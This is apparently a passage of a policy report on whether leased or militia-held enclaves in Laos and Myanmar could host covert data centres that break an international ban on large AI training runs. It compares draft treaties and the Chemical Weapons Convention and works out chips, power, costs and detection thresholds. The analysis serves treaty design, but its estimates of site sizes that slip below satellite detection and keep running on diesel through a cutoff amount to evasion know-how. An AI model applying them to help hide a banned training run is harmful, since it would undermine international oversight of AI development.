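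## Would a ban on advanced AI apply inside a leased enclave?

If Laos joined a ban on advanced AI, the ban would apply in the Golden Triangle zone as it does in Vientiane, because leased land remains part of the host state's territory. Enforcement can be much weaker in an enclave, depending on the host. Laos could probably enforce the ban in its enclave if its leaders wanted to. Myanmar could sign the same ban but would still have to bargain with a militia to enforce it in Shwe Kokko. A state that did not join would have no duty to enforce the ban.

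### Treaty law and leased land

Laos and Myanmar are both parties to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 29, a treaty binds each party "in respect of its entire territory" unless the parties show a different intention. A ninety-nine-year concession does not show such an intention, because it is a deal between one state and a company, and the other parties to the treaty had no part in it.

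Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its internal law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The Golden Triangle concession and the decrees on the zone are part of Lao law, so Laos could not excuse a breach by saying that a company runs the zone. If Laos closed the company's data centre to comply, the company might sue for compensation, as Honduras Próspera has done over the repeal of its zone's law, but Laos would still be bound by the treaty.

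Delegating authority may even make the host's position worse. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under those rules, a company's acts count as acts of the state when the company is using governmental power that the state's law gave it. If guards using powers from a Lao decree turned inspectors away, the refusal would count as an act of Laos.

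It is harder to show that the host has de facto control. Saw Chit Thu's militia became part of the Myanmar army's command structure in 2010, which would have made Myanmar responsible for its conduct. That responsibility has been much less clear since the militia renamed itself in 2024.

States sometimes negotiate exceptions to Article 29. When Cyprus joined the European Union in 2004, a protocol suspended EU law in the north, which the Cypriot government does not control. A host that wanted to shelter an enclave could ask for similar treatment, but it would have to ask openly, and the other parties could refuse.

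### Three hosts

| Host | Does the ban bind it in the enclave? | Who could enforce the ban there | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party that controls the ground, such as Laos | Yes | Its own police and soldiers | It warns or spares the concession holder |
| A party that does not, such as Myanmar at Shwe Kokko | Yes | The armed group, under pressure or for money | Inspectors cannot get in |
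| A non-party | No | Nobody has a duty to | The host profits from staying out |

Myanmar would keep some duties even where it has lost control. In the Ilaşcu case in 2004, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moldova still had to use whatever diplomatic, economic and legal means it had to protect people in Transnistria, a breakaway region it did not control. The ruling concerns a European treaty and does not bind Myanmar, but the same reasoning would suit an AI ban. Myanmar could stop chips at its own ports and ask its neighbours to cut off supplies, as it did with Shwe Kokko's electricity in 2023.

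Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A developer in such a country could train a model of any size without breaking local law. It would also need an enclave less, because it could build on ordinary land with the government's support. The host might still prefer the data centre to be in a privately run zone, so that it could deny knowing about it if other states threatened sanctions.

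### Tiger products in the Golden Triangle

Laos has already failed to enforce a treaty in the Golden Triangle zone. It is a party to CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species, which bans cross-border commercial trade in tigers and other species close to extinction. In March 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group in London, published *Sin City*, a report written with Education for Nature Vietnam.

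The investigators found traders in the zone openly selling products from tigers, leopards, elephants, rhinos, pangolins and helmeted hornbills. *Golden Triangle A Haven For Peddlers Of Endangered Species' Meat, Body Parts*, in International Business Times, quotes a passage saying there was "not even a pretense of enforcement". CITES leaves most sales within a country to national law, so a shop selling tiger bone does not by itself prove a breach. But no wild rhinos or helmeted hornbills live in Laos, so at least some of the goods must have crossed a border. The investigators also expected tigers bred in the zone to supply both local customers and buyers in China, according to the environmental news site Mongabay (2015).

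Laos reacted quickly. On 31 March the Vientiane Times reported that four restaurants in the zone had closed and that officials had confiscated and burnt illegal wildlife products. Several agencies apparently took part. In EIA's *‘Sin City’ wildlife raids a start but what about the long-term?*, the campaigners welcomed the raids but asked why officials had burnt evidence that prosecutors would need. It was unclear whether anyone faced charges.

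EIA's *Footage reveals criminal-run tiger ‘farms’ in Laos have actually been expanded* reports that later covert filming found that tiger and bear breeding in Laos had greatly expanded. The finding covers the whole country, so it is weak evidence about the zone's own restaurants. When the United States sanctioned Zhao Wei almost three years after the raids, its accusations still included wildlife trafficking.

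The four closures suggest that Laos could enforce CITES in the zone when it chose to. Officials entered it within weeks of bad publicity, long before Chinese police arrived in 2023. But they had left the trade alone until foreigners exposed it, and then acted against tenants rather than the concession holder, as they did again in the 2024 scam raids.

An AI prohibition would be harder to enforce this way. Campaigners could find tiger products by walking into a shop, but a training run needs no customers, so it could be kept out of public view. Delay would also do more harm. Closing a restaurant a year late still stops its future sales, but a finished AI model fits on a hard drive, and someone can copy it before the police arrive.

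The campaigners suggested using CITES to put pressure on governments, according to Mongabay. The convention's members can recommend that countries stop trading in listed species with a state that fails to comply. Laos might care less about such a penalty than about its largest casino investor.

### The compute limits in the draft agreements

Researchers have published full drafts of an AI prohibition. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI presents it in its *Summary* (2026) as one example of such an agreement. *An international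 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is earlier and much shorter.

Both drafts would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues add several lower limits:

- **10²³ FLOP** is the most that anyone could spend on further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Many such models are already public, so the agreement could not recall them, but it could forbid large changes to them.
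- **10²² FLOP** is the level above which a training run would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Sixteen H100s**, or other chips of equal capacity, is the largest group that could stay outside a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Miotti would regulate training that uses 10²¹ FLOP or more, but defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. AI training usually uses shorter numbers, which chips process faster, so a developer could argue that its operations did not count. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

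These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times as much training compute as the ban would allow. Ten thousand H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, and a hundred H100s, worth about $3 million, would take 117 days.

The smallest violations would not need an enclave. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which they consider impractical. At the same speed, however, those chips would reach the 10²³ limit on modifying older models in 73 days, and they would fit in a flat in any city. An enclave becomes useful only for larger groups of chips that a landlord elsewhere would notice or report.

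The draft would not require scam operators to declare office computers like those seized at Shwe Kokko, because even thousands of them probably have less computing capacity than sixteen H100 chips.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so they would let the head of their proposed technical body tighten the limits immediately for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the tighter limits.

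### Territory, inspectors and private companies

The fifteen articles contain no clause on leased land. Each party would have to prevent the development of superintelligence within its "borders and jurisdictions" and stop any entity in its jurisdiction from training above the limits. That plainly covers a company with a concession in Laos. But none of the twenty definitions covers jurisdiction, so parties could dispute whether these duties extend to territory a government no longer controls.

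An inspection of a suspected secret site would begin with evidence from a party or from the technical body. The United States and China, the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, would both have to approve it. The state where the site is located would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected state could object to particular inspectors and would face at most twenty such inspections a year.

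The host state's 24-hour deadline is the weak point in applying a ban to an enclave. Laos gave the Golden Triangle's scam companies a public deadline in 2024, but under a ban it would have to act much faster and without announcing it. Myanmar could promise access to Shwe Kokko but might be unable to provide it, because a militia controls entry.

Miotti's draft would require much less. Parties would report where they have large concentrations of AI hardware and promise to negotiate rules for independent investigators, so a host that wanted to protect an enclave could keep negotiating for years. But the draft bans possessing or using a model above the limit, as well as developing one, so an enclave could not lawfully keep a model trained elsewhere.

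Private developers often spread their work over several countries. Parties to the longer draft could not fund, host, teach or supervise banned AI research. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in another operates chips in a third, which all three states would have to stop. These prohibitions apply only to research, and the separate article on training has no equivalent.

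Employees, contractors and suppliers who reported a violation would get protection from retaliation, and parties would have to offer them asylum. This could matter more in an enclave than elsewhere, because an electrician at Shwe Kokko, for example, could not safely complain to the militia but might be able to cross the river to Thailand.

### Hosts that stay out

The longer draft would deny AI chips to countries that don't join, and members could not normally sell them chipmaking equipment. This is meant to encourage countries to join, since members could keep using AI chips under supervision. The incentive would be strong for a rich country with its own AI companies but weak for a poor country with almost none, which might earn more by renting land to one developer that already had smuggled chips.

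If trade restrictions failed, parties could use sanctions and then what the draft calls "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and destroying a data centre by military force. Parties would need credible evidence and, except in emergencies, could take these actions only as a last resort. They could act against any "other actor" or any state, including one that had not joined. Miotti's proposal has no article on non-parties, though members would report suspected projects to the United Nations Security Council.

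Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That is legally doubtful against a non-party, because Article 51 refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many governments deny that it allows a strike against a danger that is still developing. A non-party would not have agreed to any wider reading.

If Myanmar joined, it would accept in advance that measured protective actions are not acts of aggression, so other states could claim its consent to act against a data centre at Shwe Kokko. Lawyers might still dispute whether such a general clause authorises a particular attack. A strike on the town could also kill people whom the operators were holding there by force, and the draft requires parties to limit civilian harm only "wherever practical".

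A host could not easily leave the agreement, either. Any party that wanted to withdraw would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment.

### "Jurisdiction or control"

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has more careful wording on territory. Under Article I, as printed in the Irish Treaty Series (2000), each party must destroy chemical weapons factories in any place "under its jurisdiction or control". Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, divides the duty on private activity into three parts:

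1. A party must prohibit people and companies from doing anything the convention bans, anywhere on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction, and must pass criminal laws against it.
2. It must not permit banned activity in any place under its control.
3. It must extend those criminal laws to its own nationals, wherever they are.

The first duty depends on territory, so it covers a leased enclave without a specific provision on leases. Laos would have to outlaw banned activity in the Golden Triangle zone even if no Lao officer could enter it, and Myanmar would have the same duty at Shwe Kokko.

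The second duty covers land that one state runs inside another. At Guantánamo Bay, for example, it binds the United States, while the first binds Cuba. The same wording in an AI prohibition would suit data embassies and the foreign-run data centres in Saudi Arabia's draft law. The "borders and jurisdictions" wording of Scher and colleagues is weaker here, because a state that secretly directed a militia across its border could deny having jurisdiction there. It would be harder to deny control if its officers gave the orders.

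However the treaty defined control, it would not bind the militia, because only states are parties. One state could therefore still have a duty to police Shwe Kokko even though no state controlled it.

The two inspection systems also differ:

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land covered | Borders and jurisdictions | Mostly jurisdiction | Territory, jurisdiction and control |
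| Inspection of a suspected site | Needs American and Chinese approval | Left to later negotiation | Any party can demand one |
| Non-parties | No chips, then sanctions or force | No article | Limits on trade in listed chemicals |
| A party's citizens abroad | No general clause | No general clause | Its criminal law must cover them |

A challenge inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it within twelve hours. This is a lower barrier than requiring two rival powers to approve. Yet no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so a right to inspect can go untested for decades. Scher and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their many precedents show that a mechanism is feasible but not that it would work.

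### Clauses that would reach an enclave

Neither draft would need much rewriting to cover enclaves. The following additions would help, roughly in order of how little they ask of the host:

- **Citizens and companies abroad.** Every party would apply its criminal law to its citizens wherever they trained a banned model. The Chemical Weapons Convention's version covers only natural persons. An AI clause should add companies, since the Golden Triangle's concession holder is registered in Hong Kong. It should add residents too, because people in this business change nationality, as She Zhijiang did.
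- **Suppliers.** Parties would forbid anyone in their jurisdiction to sell electricity, data connections, chips or repairs to an undeclared data centre. The existing ban on hosting and funding research could simply extend to training.
- **Leases and zones.** The ban would apply whatever a lease, concession or zone law provided, and parties could make no reservations. Every concession would have to admit inspectors and rule out compensation for closing an illegal data centre. Without this, an investor's claim for billions of dollars might discourage a poor host from acting.
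- **Access when the host fails.** A party that could not open a site within 24 hours would agree in advance to specific steps by others, such as a blockade of the site's supplies or entry by a named inspection force.

One objection is that a weak host cannot carry out such clauses. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass laws and set up a national authority, according to its inspection body, the OPCW. *National Implementation Measures*, by the London group VERTIC, explains that they must also supervise private companies that handle dangerous chemicals anywhere under their jurisdiction or control. Myanmar could pass the laws and set up the authority in its capital without changing anything at Shwe Kokko. Iraq had been a party for five years when Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014 and began to make sulphur mustard, a chemical weapon. A military campaign ended that production.

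This objection is convincing for the clauses on leases and inspection, which depend on the host's police. It is weaker against the first two clauses, which China, Thailand and the United States could enforce without entering the enclave. Thailand's arrest of She Zhijiang shows that a developer who travels can be arrested under another state's law. But his extradition took years, and a large cluster of chips could finish a banned training run in days. A ban on selling chips would probably be harder to evade than Thailand's power cuts at Shwe Kokko, because specialised chips have far fewer suppliers than the diesel used to replace grid power.

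Laos presents a different difficulty. It has the power to act but might choose not to, because a data centre could make the state's own share in the Golden Triangle venture more valuable. A clause letting foreign inspectors enter when the host fails to act would address this, but it would be the hardest clause to get Laos to sign. Laos has allowed Chinese police to work in the zone for particular operations, but giving foreign inspectors a standing right to enter would be a much larger concession.

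## Could an enclave run a data centre large enough to matter without being found or cut off?

An enclave the size of Shwe Kokko could probably power a data centre large enough to break the strictest proposed limits on AI training, and outsiders might not stop it in time. The enclave could not power a data centre like those that train the leading models unless a neighbour or the host state gave it a large new supply of electricity, and satellites would probably show the construction. Whether an enclave could evade a ban therefore depends mainly on where the ban sets its limit.

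### A worked example

An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. We can assume that it achieves 40 per cent of that speed in training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and that it draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

A thousand of these chips do 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, so they would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which both draft agreements would ban training. They would draw 1.4 megawatts, less than a fifth of the 8 megawatts that Thailand once contracted to sell to Shwe Kokko.

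Leading models take far more computation. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is 500 times the limit in the drafts. A hundred thousand of the example's chips would need about 145 days and 140 megawatts to do this. That much power is more than seventeen times the Shwe Kokko contract, and more than twice what Myanmar's national grid supplied to all of Karen State in 2022.

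Other estimates suggest that these assumptions slightly overstate the difficulty for the developer. Epoch AI puts the Grok 4 run at 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours, or 1.26 kilowatts a chip and about 102 days on 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Corrections of this size would not close the seventeenfold gap.

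Even the larger site is modest by current standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three American sites with 1,037, 946 and 824 megawatts in November 2026, counting only the computing hardware. Excluding cooling, the example would need roughly 117 megawatts, about a ninth as much as the largest of these. Yet 100,000 H100s at one site was the world record in September 2024. The record has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI.

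The two sites differ as much in cost as in electricity use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that a data centre in Nebraska with the capacity of 199,000 H100s cost $9 billion. At the same price per chip, the thousand-chip site would cost about $45 million and the larger one about $4.5 billion. The larger site would therefore cost almost as much as the Golden Triangle zone's operators say they have spent on all its infrastructure and buildings, which is over $5 billion according to Vientiane Times' *Golden Triangle SEZ spends US$5 billion on development*.

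An ordinary developer can rent chips instead of buying them, and Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 training run cost $490 million on that basis. A developer in an enclave would have to buy the chips, because no lawful cloud company would rent them out for a banned run. The developer could reuse them afterwards if nobody had seized them.

### How the limit changes the answer

Proposals to ban large AI training runs set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals, four of which specify a limit on training compute. One sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Andrea Miotti proposed a limit of 10²⁴ in a 2023 draft treaty and is the lead author of one of the plans with the 10²⁷ limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier suggestions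 as low as 10²¹, though some of these are thresholds for regulation rather than a ban.

The table shows what the example's chips would need to reach each level in a hundred days.

| Limit (FLOP) | Chips | Megawatts | Share of Shwe Kokko's old 8-megawatt contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 | One-twentieth |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 | Half |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 | Five times |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 405 | Fifty times |

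With a limit of 10²⁷, anyone who broke the ban from an enclave like Shwe Kokko would make it one of the larger power consumers in the region, but exceeding a limit of 10²⁴ would take a trivial amount of electricity.

The higher limit is not necessarily better, because a limit has to be below the level where training becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low one partly because capable models were already just above it. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. The example's thousand chips could do that much computation in 116 and 145 days respectively. Both models were near the frontier in 2025 but are well behind it now, so a developer who only repeated such a run would gain little over what anyone can already download.

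Better algorithms would change that. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds a year from 2025, then in a little under three years Shwe Kokko's old 8 megawatts would be enough to train a model as able as Grok 4, with the run still lasting 145 days. In less than six years, training it would take under 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could do it without breaking the limit, unless the parties had lowered the limit by then.

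The rate might not hold, because thousands of researchers achieved it while free to work and publish, and the longer draft would ban much of that research. Newer chips would also help a developer if they still reached the enclave, since performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. If the ban on research and the controls on chips both worked, the power an enclave needs would fall much more slowly.

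Lowering the limit as algorithms improve brings smaller sites within the ban, and smaller sites are harder to find.

### What outsiders could find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips held elsewhere. They ask how small a site can be before the known methods for each job fail. As sites get smaller, the methods for finding hidden ones fail first.

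Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reveal most data centres above about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts, if the owners are not trying to hide them. An automated classifier that they cite identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single open-source analysis. Intelligence agencies may do much better. When owners do try to hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered ones of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

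By this measure, outsiders would probably find the example's larger site but could easily miss the smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten assume a search of the whole world, though, where they estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres draw more than 1 megawatt, not counting other kinds of building. Outsiders looking for a site in an enclave would have to search only one town.

Campaigners and journalists have also watched these towns in satellite images for years, so a developer who moved there would have armed guards but would not be anonymous. Observers would still struggle to prove what a suspicious building contained, because the militia controls who gets in.

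The parties to an agreement could list places where the host government cannot guarantee access and monitor all of them from the start, using regular satellite and thermal images and reports from their electricity suppliers. Waiting for evidence about a particular building makes more sense in a country where inspectors can visit it. Laos would object to the Golden Triangle being listed beside Shwe Kokko, since Lao police work there, so the parties would need a test for inclusion that does not depend on reputation. For example, they might list a place if inspectors were refused entry on a trial visit.

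Public trackers alone would not be enough to find such a data centre. Epoch AI's list mostly covers sites of about 100 megawatts or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and Epoch AI warns that smaller ones are harder to find. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images, then studies any permits. Neither enclave is likely to publish much of that paperwork.

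### What the site would need

A developer would need chips, electricity, network links, skilled staff and a landlord who would leave the site alone. Outsiders have much more control over some of these than others.

| Need | Could outsiders see it? | Could they withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New ones, if manufacturers track them; existing ones only in part | New ones, through a handful of suppliers |
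| Electricity | At 140 megawatts, yes; at 1.4, only with a utility's help | For a large site, yes; a small one can run on generators |
| Network links | Training leaves little to see | Yes, but with little effect |
| Skilled staff | Sometimes, through colleagues, travel and informants | In part, through the law of their home countries |
| Secure tenure | The landlords are well known | In Laos, through the government; at Shwe Kokko, hardly at all |

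#### Chips

AI chips come from very few places. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and could halt production if tracking failed. Such tracking works almost as well against a small site as a large one, although a few chips are easier to steal in transit than many.

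Chips that people already own are a bigger problem. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The smaller site in the example would need a thousandth of that million, and the larger one a tenth. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced a tool that estimates who uses the chips, but the tool covers only five of the largest developers, which are the least likely to set up in Shwe Kokko.

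The stock of untraced chips probably grows each year without a register, so governments could start one before they agree on a limit or anything else. A register would help with existing export controls even if no ban followed.

Thailand would matter a great deal because goods for either enclave can arrive through it. According to Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit*, Thailand, unlike Malaysia, has no controls of its own on AI hardware. Thailand's investment board approved at least 38 data centre projects in 2025, with a planned load of about 2,066 megawatts, compared with about 350 megawatts in operation in 2024. With so much equipment due to arrive, a thousand missing chips would not stand out in the trade figures, and officials would notice only if someone had to account for each chip.

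Some proposals would put the control inside the chip. Under one design in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, a chip would stop working unless its licence was renewed from time to time, and a militia's guards could not prevent that. But in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution that security features inside chips still pose unsolved technical problems. The million or so untraced chips are all older ones, which the paper says owners might have to replace.

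#### Electricity

In February 2025 staff at the Bangkok headquarters of Thailand's electricity authority cut the power supply to Myanmar at all five border points from one control centre, according to Bangkok Post's *Power cut to scam centres along Myanmar border*. That night about 40 per cent of Shwe Kokko's usual lights were off, as Bangkok Post's *Myanmar towns powered down but not out* (2025) reported. The other 60 per cent presumably ran on generators or some other supply, which roughly indicates how much of the lost power the town could replace within a day.

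Diesel could keep the thousand-chip site running. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, it would burn about 8,400 litres a day, so a 29-day run would cost roughly $240,000 in fuel at $1 a litre. That is about half a percent of the $45 million a developer would have spent on the site. Cutting off the electricity could not stop such a run unless Thailand and Myanmar also stopped the fuel, which would hurt every household in the district.

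The larger site would burn about 840,000 litres of fuel a day, or 28 tankers of 30,000 litres. Over 145 days the fuel would cost around $120 million, less than 3 per cent of the cost of building the site. The developer could afford that, but anyone watching the road would see the tankers, and a government could stop them. Thailand has already begun to target backup power. A day after the 2025 cut, officials in one border province had orders to look for smuggled generating equipment, according to The Nation's *Thai border agencies told to watch out for smuggling of electricity materials* (2025).

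Gas would be more practical than diesel at this scale. Mobile gas turbines supplied most of the power at xAI's data centre in Memphis when it trained Grok 4, according to Epoch AI, so a very large site does not have to wait for a grid connection. But it needs a great deal of gas, and neither enclave has a known supply that large.

Laos could provide 140 megawatts if it wanted to. It exported about 38 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Lights out in Laos as electricity exports surge*, and the site would use about 3 per cent of that in a year. But most of the export lines serve foreign customers directly and don't connect to Lao consumers. The domestic grid is old, power cuts are frequent even in Vientiane's hospitals, and hydroelectric output drops in the dry season.

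New capacity is closer to the Golden Triangle zone. The Laotian Times' *Laos-China 500 kV Power Transmission Line Now Operational* (2026) describes a line that will carry power to Yunnan from a 1,000-megawatt solar project in Oudomxay, a northern province next to Bokeo. The project's first phase should produce 1.7 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 194 megawatts. Diverting most of that to a casino zone would require a decision by the Lao government and leave Chinese buyers short. Laos could not then plausibly claim to know nothing about the customer, which matters to an agreement that holds states responsible.

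Electricity sellers are best placed to detect a smaller site. Monitoring power use normally requires the local utility's cooperation, which an enclave's private managers would refuse. But when the enclave buys power from across a border, the utility belongs to a neighbour that may have signed the agreement. The parties could require such sellers to report any large, steady load and to include a right of inspection in the supply contract.

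A steady electrical load isn't enough to identify AI training, because factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Illegal mines are the closest thing the region has to illegal data centres. Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes operations that fuel organised crime and strain national grids. If miners can steal that much electricity, the grids' operators can't yet be relied on to find a hidden data centre.

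#### Network links

Outsiders could gain little by cutting the site's network links, since hard drives can carry the training data in and the finished model out. Engineers who manage the machines from abroad need only a modest connection.

Cutting Laos off from the internet would also be difficult. Internet in Laos' *Laos Strengthens Digital Backbone with New Cross-Border Links* (2025) counts 18 cross-border telecom links: six to Thailand, five to Vietnam, three to China and two each to Cambodia and Myanmar. Shwe Kokko has already replaced Thai internet with a Burmese mobile network and satellites. An agreement would do better to leave out internet cutoffs, since they would isolate residents and resistance fighters, as the Starlink restrictions did, and barely slow a training run.

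#### Skilled staff

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance, each meant to work independently. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. All three assume that inspectors have had access to the chips at some point, which an enclave's guards prevent. That leaves informants, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

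These methods need little preparation, and Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about how well they work, because the result depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Much of what outsiders know about the scam compounds in casino enclaves comes from thousands of unwilling workers who escaped, phoned home or talked to reporters. But a data centre would have perhaps a few dozen staff, well paid and there by choice.

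The data centre's employees, however, would have better options than a trafficked typist. An engineer who could run a thousand chips could find work elsewhere and would probably take an offer of asylum and immunity seriously. Many more people would know something about the site during construction, including the electricians, the drivers and whoever delivered the transformers. The longer draft's protection for informants would cover them too.

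Parties to the agreement could only partly prevent the site from getting staff. They could prosecute their citizens for working there and watch for specialists who leave the industry without explanation. Neither step would be effective against a citizen of a country outside the agreement who worked remotely from home.

#### Secure tenure

A developer with a thousand chips needs protection for a few months at most, including installation. The landlord might well prefer a steady tenant to a single theft of $30 million worth of chips. But 100,000 chips would be worth about $3 billion, more than fifteen years of Shwe Kokko's estimated profits, so the landlord would be more tempted to steal them. Rival armed groups would be tempted too, and the developer would be relying on a militia that has so far kept its headquarters town but operates in the middle of a civil war.

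Outsiders can influence Zhao Wei's tenure through the Lao government, but they have no comparable route to Chit Thu's.

### Detection without time to act

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the moment someone detects a violation. In an enclave, much of the difficulty comes afterwards.

Governments have moved against these enclaves slowly. Boten took about a year to empty, and Thailand made its wider power cut nearly two years after its first. A 29-day training run would be finished before either campaign was well under way.

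The larger site would give more warning. By Epoch AI's dates, xAI, one of the fastest builders in the industry, took five and a half months to expand from 100,000 to 200,000 H100s. A developer who matched that pace in Bokeo and then trained for 145 days would need about ten months, and the construction would be visible to satellites for the first half of that time. Outside governments would still have to hurry, but what happened in Boten suggests that a determined neighbour can do a lot in ten months.

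For small sites, the agreement therefore has to make possession the offence. The longer draft does this by requiring owners to declare any group of more than sixteen H100s, so inspectors who found a thousand undeclared chips would not have to prove how the chips had been used. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list would also cap a cluster's total speed, at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. These caps also restrict possession rather than use, but they correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, far more than the old Shwe Kokko contract could have powered.

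The response also has to be ready beforehand. An agreement could set out what a neighbour must do within days of a finding, such as suspending electricity sales and stopping deliveries of fuel and spare parts to the site. It would have to specify who pays for the lost sales, because a neighbour poorer than Thailand might otherwise hesitate to act.

### Would an enclave be a good host?

The casino enclaves have protected illegal businesses and replaced utilities soon after losing them. A developer who needed several thousand chips, too many for an ordinary landlord to overlook, might find this worth paying for. If an agreement set a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP, a site of that size could break it using less power than Shwe Kokko used to buy from Thailand, and would be about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Enclaves would matter most to an agreement with a limit near that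 level.

A data centre might also attract less hostility than the scam compounds did. Most of the crackdowns followed harm to Chinese citizens. The trafficking of one actor prompted Thailand's 2025 cut, which came hours before the Thai prime minister's official visit to China (Fortune, 2025). A data centre would hold no captives whose families could plead for their release, and its neighbours might notice only the noise of its generators.

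That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out why governments would have signed the ban. States have tolerated fraud for years. Governments that had given up a line of AI research because they feared what it might produce would have a much stronger reason to act against someone who continued it. But Thailand and Laos, the neighbours that would have to cut off the enclave, may not share that fear, and might see a quiet tenant who pays in advance. The data centre would most likely draw less public anger than the scams and much more attention from intelligence agencies, and any action would depend on whether the United States or China pressed the neighbour to act.

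The enclaves' notoriety would also make it harder to run a data centre there. American sanctions on Zhao and Yatai make supplying either legally risky, and the soldiers who raided Shwe Kokko looking for scam operators could just as easily have entered a server room. An enclave without scams would avoid this attention, but few places outside the casino towns are known to have guards who can turn the police away.

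All the Asian enclaves depend on their neighbours, and this weakness grows with the size of the site. A site with a thousand chips could run on stored diesel through a blockade, but one with a hundred thousand could not. Its developer would have to spend billions of dollars before running any computation, knowing that Thai border officials or the Lao cabinet could cut the site off. An investor in that position would surely prefer an ordinary country that had stayed out of the ban.

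Laos might become such a country, or might host AI chips openly under the agreement's rules. Its cabinet approved a draft national AI strategy in principle in September 2026, according to Internet in Laos' *Laos Is Building an AI Strategy* (2026). The plans include a data centre campus in the southern province of Savannakhet, and a 2025 agreement provided for a study of an AI special economic zone on 150 hectares in Vientiane. Both projects are still at the feasibility stage, and neither is in the Golden Triangle. If they go ahead, Laos will legally import large numbers of AI chips, and customs officers will find it harder to spot illegal ones. But Laos would also have more to lose from a violation, since the agreement's members could cut off the chips for its own data centres.

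All of this assumes that the developer has no powerful state protecting it. Such protection would probably remove most of the pressure on an enclave, since the most effective action against the casino towns came at China's urging. If China wanted a data centre in the Golden Triangle zone to stay open, it is hard to see who would close it. The same would be true of an American client that depended on the United States for its security.

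Such a state would usually have better sites at home, where it could guard the data centre with its own soldiers and supply it from its own power stations. It would go abroad because inspectors were already counting chips at home and because a private company on foreign land would let it deny involvement. But it would have to trust a casino owner or a militia commander with the secret, and rivals might be watching the enclave anyway.

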